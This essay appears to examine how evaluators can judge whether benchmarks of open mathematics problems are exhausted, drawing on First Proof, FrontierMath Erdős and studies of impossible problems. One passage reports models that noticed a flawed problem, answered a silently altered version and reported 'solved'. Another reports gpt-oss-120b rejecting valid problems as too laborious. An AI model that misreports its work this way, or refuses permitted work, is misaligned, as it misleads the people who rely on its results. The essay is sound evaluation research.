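TPTP attaches a release number to every rating, and benchmarks of open problems could easily attach a date. A rating such as "unsolved by these five models in September 2026" will still be true after someone finds a solution, while "very hard" may not be. The rating should also state the solvers' budget. Theorem provers usually solve most of the problems they can within a short time, so TPTP's 300-second limit makes little difference to its ratings. On *OEIS Open*, however, language models kept solving more conjectures as the budget grew.

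Such ratings are crude, though, when few systems are tested. In the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, Astra solved problems 74 and 126, and the other four models solved none, so TPTP's rule would discard those four. The two solved problems would then be rated 0.00, or "easy", and the remaining 66 would be rated 1.00. Keeping all five models would raise the two solved problems to 0.80, but it would not separate the 66 unsolved ones from one another, and those are the problems that evaluators most want to sort.

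Running more systems would help, but it is expensive. By 2023, TPTP's companion library of solutions held results from about 1.09 million runs by 87 provers and prover variants. The budget for one attempt at FrontierMath Erdős is $300, and at that price the same number of runs would cost about $327 million.

Bounds can also be used for questions that ask for a number. In the plane-colouring problem, ruling out 5 colours left only 6 and 7 as possible answers. For some other numerical questions, one of the two bounds is too weak to be of much use. GPT-5.4 Pro's record in HorizonMath's triangle problem is an area of 0.1091. An area can't be negative, so the record can fall by at most 0.1091, but without a better lower bound than zero, nobody can tell whether it is close to the minimum.

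Most conjectures don't have even a weak enclosure. A computer can check Goldbach's conjecture for another billion even numbers, but infinitely many will remain unchecked and the conjecture will be no closer to a proof. For some conjectures, partial results can narrow what is left to prove, but they don't measure how much work remains. OpenAI's October result on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, still left a whole strip to rule out, but a full proof followed the next month.

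## When can an evaluator say that a benchmark is exhausted?

One new solution proves that a benchmark of open problems was not exhausted the day before. Proving that it is exhausted requires an argument about every remaining item, so it helps to sort the N items into four groups:

N = s + i + f + d

An evaluator can be sure that a benchmark is exhausted only when every item has an accepted solution, an accepted proof that it is impossible, or a fault that would make any submission fail. Until then, the evaluator has only evidence about the undecided items, and some of it is much weaker than it looks.

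### Coverage that stops rising

The easiest evidence to collect is flat coverage, which means that nobody has solved another item for some time. If systems from several developers all leave the same items unsolved, a single model's blind spots can't explain the plateau. If larger budgets don't help either, it is less likely that the remaining items just take more resources to solve. Evaluators can run a new generation of models to test whether the earlier ones shared a limit.

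Suppose a benchmark initially has a 50% chance of being exhausted, and each new generation of models has a 50% chance of solving at least one more item if any solvable item is left. After three generations without a new solution, the probability of exhaustion rises to 89%. If the chance per generation is only 10%, the probability rises to 58%. Nobody knows this chance for a real benchmark. Slightly newer models solved the hypergraph problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems after older ones had failed every time, so a lack of new solutions within one generation is weak evidence of exhaustion.

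Flat coverage at one budget is also weak evidence that a benchmark is exhausted. Adamczewski and Bloom found that spending more on the Erdős conjectures produced more solutions, and they call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts. Without such a study, an evaluator can't tell whether the list is exhausted or the next solution would cost twice the budget.

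### First Proof and sealed solutions

A second kind of evidence comes from problems that are known to be solvable but whose solutions are secret. If a system solves most of these problems but none of the open ones, lack of ability becomes a less convincing explanation for its failures.

*First Proof* is the best-developed test of this kind. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) kept the answers to its first ten questions encrypted for a short time in February 2026 and planned no formal grading. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some of the submitted solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done.

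Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the stricter version that followed:

1. Mathematicians contributed problems from their research that they had already solved, with unpublished proofs of at most 8 pages.
2. They tried the problems on several leading models, using a service that kept no data. The organisers dropped two candidates that followed quickly from published results. None of the models solved any of the final ten within the 30-minute limit.
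3. A specialist refereed each human solution.
4. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human help.
5. Thirty referees graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees for each. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without a further check.

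Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

For the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers raised the limit on the human proofs to 12 pages and introduced negative scores. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A system that submitted nothing scored zero. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises a system's expected score only when its answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

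The results of both batches are as follows:

| | Second batch (June 2026) | Third batch (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10, for $3,186 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model on its own | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
| Solved by at least one system | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

ProofCouncil is an academic system that relies mainly on OpenAI's models but also consults models from Anthropic and Google. The model tested on its own was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and GPT-6 Astra in October. The June scores are slightly uncertain because some solutions were close to the pass mark. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives six or seven for ProofCouncil and four or five for ChatGPT. The June test also included a system from UCLA, which cost $4,799, and one from Princeton, which cost about $1,014. If ProofCouncil's score was seven, these two solved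 no additional problems.

In October, the academic system MerLean solved 4 problems. Siege, an Anthropic system based on Claude Opus 5.5, solved 3 and declined to submit answers to 5 others. Humanize, which uses the downloadable model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and solved none. First Proof (2026) counts every problem as solved by at least one system, ignoring faults in citation and exposition.

The third batch is therefore exhausted in the strict sense, with s = 10 and d = 0. The organisers could say so on the day they published the results, which nobody can do with a list of open problems.

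### The limits of First Proof

A score of 9 out of 10 is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The improvement from 7 to 9 is also hard to interpret because the problems were different and the proofs were allowed to be longer. Even the 12-page limit is short for research mathematics. OpenAI's written disproof of the unit distance conjecture has 18 pages and would not have qualified.

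Grading takes a lot of work. The referees met for two days in June and again in October, and Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Adamczewski and Bloom object that the grading has to be repeated for every new system. The problems can't be reused in the same way, because the organisers publish the solutions with the results. When the developers of a system called Ansatz tested it on the third batch, a language model compared its results with the published answers but didn't review the proofs. First Proof plans to write another batch for January 2027.

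Even a problem with a sealed solution may lack a complete answer. One June problem asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted sums always holds. The contributors' proof establishes it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that it holds up to 1/3, but thought that proving this might be as hard as a conjecture that has been only partly resolved for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil passed with a different partial answer, which covered p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and gave counterexamples for nearly all values above 1/3. The problem was solvable under First Proof's rules because the referees could accept an answer, but nobody had a complete answer to the question as worded.

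### Comparing sealed problems with open ones

Suppose a system solves 90% of the sealed problems but none of the ten remaining open problems. If the open problems were like the sealed ones, the chance of this would be one in ten billion. So the open problems must be different, but they could be harder without being impossible.

GPT-6 Astra's results show how badly this comparison can mislead. The model solved 7 of First Proof's ten problems in October. At that rate it would have solved about 48 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, but its official score was 2. Someone who took the First Proof problems as a fair control might have concluded that most of the other 66 were impossible, but people and AI systems had solved 15 of them by 29 October.

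The two tests differ greatly in their working conditions and their problems. Astra could search the web and write ordinary mathematical prose for First Proof, but it had to work offline and write in Lean for the Erdős conjectures. The contributors to First Proof had solved their problems in a few hours to several months, whereas many of the Erdős conjectures had been open for decades.

Human working time isn't a reliable way to match problems. In the second batch, a problem on random processes had taken its three contributors 4–5 weeks, and one system solved it with an approach that impressed the referees. But no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth of MIT had solved in about two weeks, using a third of his working time.

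Some benchmarks include both solved and open problems. *PACE* (2026) introduces ResearchProofBench, which has 51 tasks with known proofs, drawn from 24 papers, as well as open conjectures. The systems don't see the known proofs while they work, but a model may have learned them in training because the papers are published. Its score on the tasks with known proofs would then be too high, and its failures on the conjectures would seem to be stronger evidence that they are impossible to solve than they really are.

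A better control would be a problem from the same list as the open problems, tested under the same rules and budget. For instance, someone who solves an Erdős conjecture could keep the proof private for a few weeks while evaluators test other systems on the conjecture. Such controls would still tend to be easier than the open problems, since somebody has just solved them, but the bias would be much smaller than with problems borrowed from another test.

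### Planting impossible items

Evaluators can also plant items that they know to be impossible and check whether a system identifies them. If it identifies nearly all of them and rarely labels a solvable item impossible, its label for an undecided item is some evidence of whether that item is solvable. Suppose it labels 90% of impossible items as impossible, but also 5% of solvable ones. That label then multiplies the odds that an item is impossible by 18, which raises a starting probability of 25% to 86%.

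*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. The two versions of a problem differ in one given value or assumption, which makes one version impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. The other data imply that the beam's left end rises 3.49 mm, but the flawed version gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downwards. Two independent methods of calculation had to agree on every answer. The prompts didn't warn that a problem might be flawed, and the models had to finish with "solved" or "cannot solve".

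GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at solving problems doesn't fully explain the differences. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19. Yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the flawed problems, four times as many as Opus 4.8.

Thirteen of the models rarely rejected valid problems. The exception, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so a rejection from this model would be slight evidence that a problem is solvable.

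The better models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of the 90 flawed problems they received. In 11 of those cases, the model stated the flaw, quietly or openly replaced the problem with one that made sense, answered that, and reported "solved". On the beam problem, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest and then ignored it. On a benchmark of open problems, a verifier would reject such an answer and record an ordinary failure, even though the reply identified the flaw. Auditors can therefore find faulty problems with little effort by reading the failed attempts.

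The wording of the options also matters. Yang and Wang retested four models, replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

Smaller models do much worse in mathematics. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested six small open models on 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants with missing or contradictory information. With an ordinary prompt, the best model recognised only about a quarter of the unsolvable problems. When the prompt allowed that a problem might be unsolvable, the models recognised many more but also gave up on more solvable problems.

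The same study suggests that models sometimes have the relevant information and don't use it. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether a problem was solvable. On unsolvable problems in English, the written verdicts of one model, Gemma-4-31B, agreed with the classifier 27% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 76% with the other prompt. However, the classifier may partly have learned to detect editing, because the unsolvable problems were all altered versions of solvable ones.

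The method used to make the impossible items limits what they can show. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes a typical method. A model plans a contradiction and inserts it into a competition problem, then a second check uses the plan and the altered problem to confirm that the problem is unsolvable. People then verify the final test set. Someone who looks in the right place can find such a contradiction in minutes. But the reasons a mathematical object does not exist may take a research paper to explain, and Astra's score of 30 out of 30 on problems about beams and turbine discs is no evidence that it would recognize such a case.

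First Proof's method could supply harder impossible items. If mathematicians have an unpublished proof that some object doesn't exist, an evaluator can ask systems to construct it. Sucharit Sarkar's problem in the June batch came close to this. The task was to determine whether a certain space can always be shrunk continuously to a point. Sarkar and his co-authors had spent two or three hours trying to prove a statement that would have suggested that the answer was yes, and then found a counterexample.

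### How to accept a proof of impossibility

A verifier that looks for an object can't accept a proof that no such object exists, so a benchmark needs a separate way to accept impossibility proofs, with its own standard of evidence. If wrong answers lose points and the referees expected a construction, such a proof could even score lower than no answer.

That standard has to be strict because a system could otherwise clear the whole list by calling every unsolved problem impossible. The model gpt-oss-120b did something similar when it refused valid problems because they were laborious.

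The prove-or-disprove format lets a model settle a false conjecture but not an independent one. Independence is a theorem about the axioms, so the evaluator would have to accept a proof of a different statement from the benchmark's. Proofs that Lean can't easily express need human referees. Epoch AI waits for mathematicians to accept such claims about FrontierMath: Open Problems. This is sensible for a small organisation, but Howlett notes that refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more, and by then several new models may have used up their budgets on the item. Evaluators could suspend the item in the meantime with a temporary label such as "claimed impossible", and restore it if the proof failed.

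Mathematicians can learn a lot about an item from a result that doesn't decide it. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of a proof that an Erdős conjecture would imply the Collatz conjecture or some other famous unsolved problem. Mathematicians would often treat such a result as the last word, but it earns no credit on the benchmark. This is the right rule for judging exhaustion, because the result shows that the Erdős conjecture would be extremely hard to prove but leaves it undecided.

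### Auditing what is left

Evaluators can also reduce d by finding that the leftover items are faulty. Unlike an item proved impossible, a faulty item may be repairable. At the end of FrontierMath's Tier 4, auditors corrected most of the faulty problems, and AI then solved them. A repaired item becomes undecided again, so an audit can make a benchmark less exhausted than it seemed.

Auditors of open problems can check how the items relate to one another, as well as the wording and the verifier. *OpenFrontiers* rejected five candidates late in its construction and replaced them from a reserve. Two overlapped with items already admitted, two more were duplicates or special cases, and the fifth, Vaught's conjecture, had a faulty formal version. Such a check can show that an item is badly made, but an item that passes may still be impossible to solve.

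### Four decisions behind one word

When people call a benchmark "saturated", they may be arguing for any of four decisions, which need different evidence:

| Decision | When it makes sense | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Stop ranking systems by their scores | The gaps between the best systems are within the measurement error | Easy, once a stronger system appears |
| Stop reporting a percentage | The list keeps changing, or readers would take 100% for the reachable maximum | Easy, by fixing the list |
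| Replace items | Items are faulty or duplicated, or their solutions are public | Hard, because old and new scores are no longer comparable |
| Retire the benchmark | No undecided items remain, or new results aren't worth their cost | Hard, because later systems will have no scores |

Evaluators often make one of these decisions without the others. Epoch AI has never reported percentages for FrontierMath: Open Problems, but it still tests new models on the list. First Proof reports scores out of ten and replaces all ten problems every time. If evaluators had retired FrontierMath Erdős because four of the first five models tested tied at zero, they would have confused the first decision with the fourth.

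### Applying the tests to the Erdős conjectures

An evaluator could work through the evidence in this order:

1. Fix the list and a date, and count the items that anyone has solved.
2. Compare the count with the previous one. If it has risen, the benchmark wasn't exhausted at the earlier date, and the remaining items need more attempts before anyone calls them impossible.
3. If the count is flat, check how the failed attempts ended. Then try larger budgets, systems from other developers and the next generation of models.
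4. Run sealed problems and planted impossible items under the same rules.
5. Audit the undecided items, and judge any claims that they are impossible.
6. Make the four decisions separately.

For FrontierMath Erdős, the second step is enough, since the number of solved problems rose from 0 in August 2026 to 17 by 29 October. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's October release, which "solved many of the problems at once". A few weeks without new solutions before that release would have looked like flat coverage.

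The increase shows only that solvable conjectures were left before the latest solution. In theory, the other 51 could all be unsolvable. But the benchmark accepts disproofs, so each of them would have to be a conjecture that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Even if each had a 40% chance of being unsolvable, which is far too pessimistic, and the chances were independent, the probability that all 51 were unsolvable would be about 5 in 10²¹, so the list was not exhausted in late October.

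The official scores, 2 for Astra and 0 for the other models, are only weak evidence that Astra is better. If two equally good systems had two successes between them, both would go to the same system half the time. The percentage of conjectures solved is still useful because the list is fixed, provided that later models are scored only on conjectures that were open when their training data ended. A conjecture doesn't need to be replaced just because it has been solved, since it can still test older models. Retiring the benchmark would make no sense with up to 51 conjectures undecided.

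The third and fourth steps would matter later. Suppose that in a few years people and AI systems have solved 60 of the conjectures, mathematicians have proved 4 independent of the axioms, 1 has turned out to be misstated beyond repair, and 3 remain unsolved after three generations of models. The evaluator could then say that the reachable maximum is between 60 and 63. Calling the benchmark exhausted would still mean guessing that the last three conjectures are out of reach, but that would be a fairly good guess if the systems were also solving nearly all of the sealed problems.

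### Is saturation a problem?

Greg Burnham told the Epoch AI podcast that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He thinks even a benchmark that AI saturates on the day of its release is very useful, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. His colleague Tom Adamczewski agreed that benchmarks are worth their growing cost, but said that evaluators would be in a much worse position if every benchmark were saturated.

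Burnham is right about the first perfect score. Systems solved all ten problems in First Proof's third batch, and that result is more informative than if the organisers had made the batch too hard for any system. The next system to score 10 on similar problems will add less information, and the tenth such system will add almost none. Adamczewski worries about those later systems, which evaluators could no longer tell apart.

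Low scores are also informative. A model that solves none of the 68 conjectures probably has a success rate below about 4% on similar conjectures at that budget. Burnham recommends regularly testing AI on tasks it clearly can't do, so that evaluators notice when its abilities jump. Open problems suit this purpose, but a problem that can't be solved won't reveal even a large jump.

Epoch AI also argues that open problems may not suit simple accuracy scores but that each one is a valuable case study. This is clearly true of a solved problem. Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture would be worth having even if every other item on the list were faulty. An unsolved problem is still mathematically interesting, but another failed attempt at it may teach an evaluator very little. Running one more model on the 51 remaining conjectures costs up to $15,300. That seems cheap if the model might solve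 several of them, but hard to justify if it is no stronger than one that has already failed.
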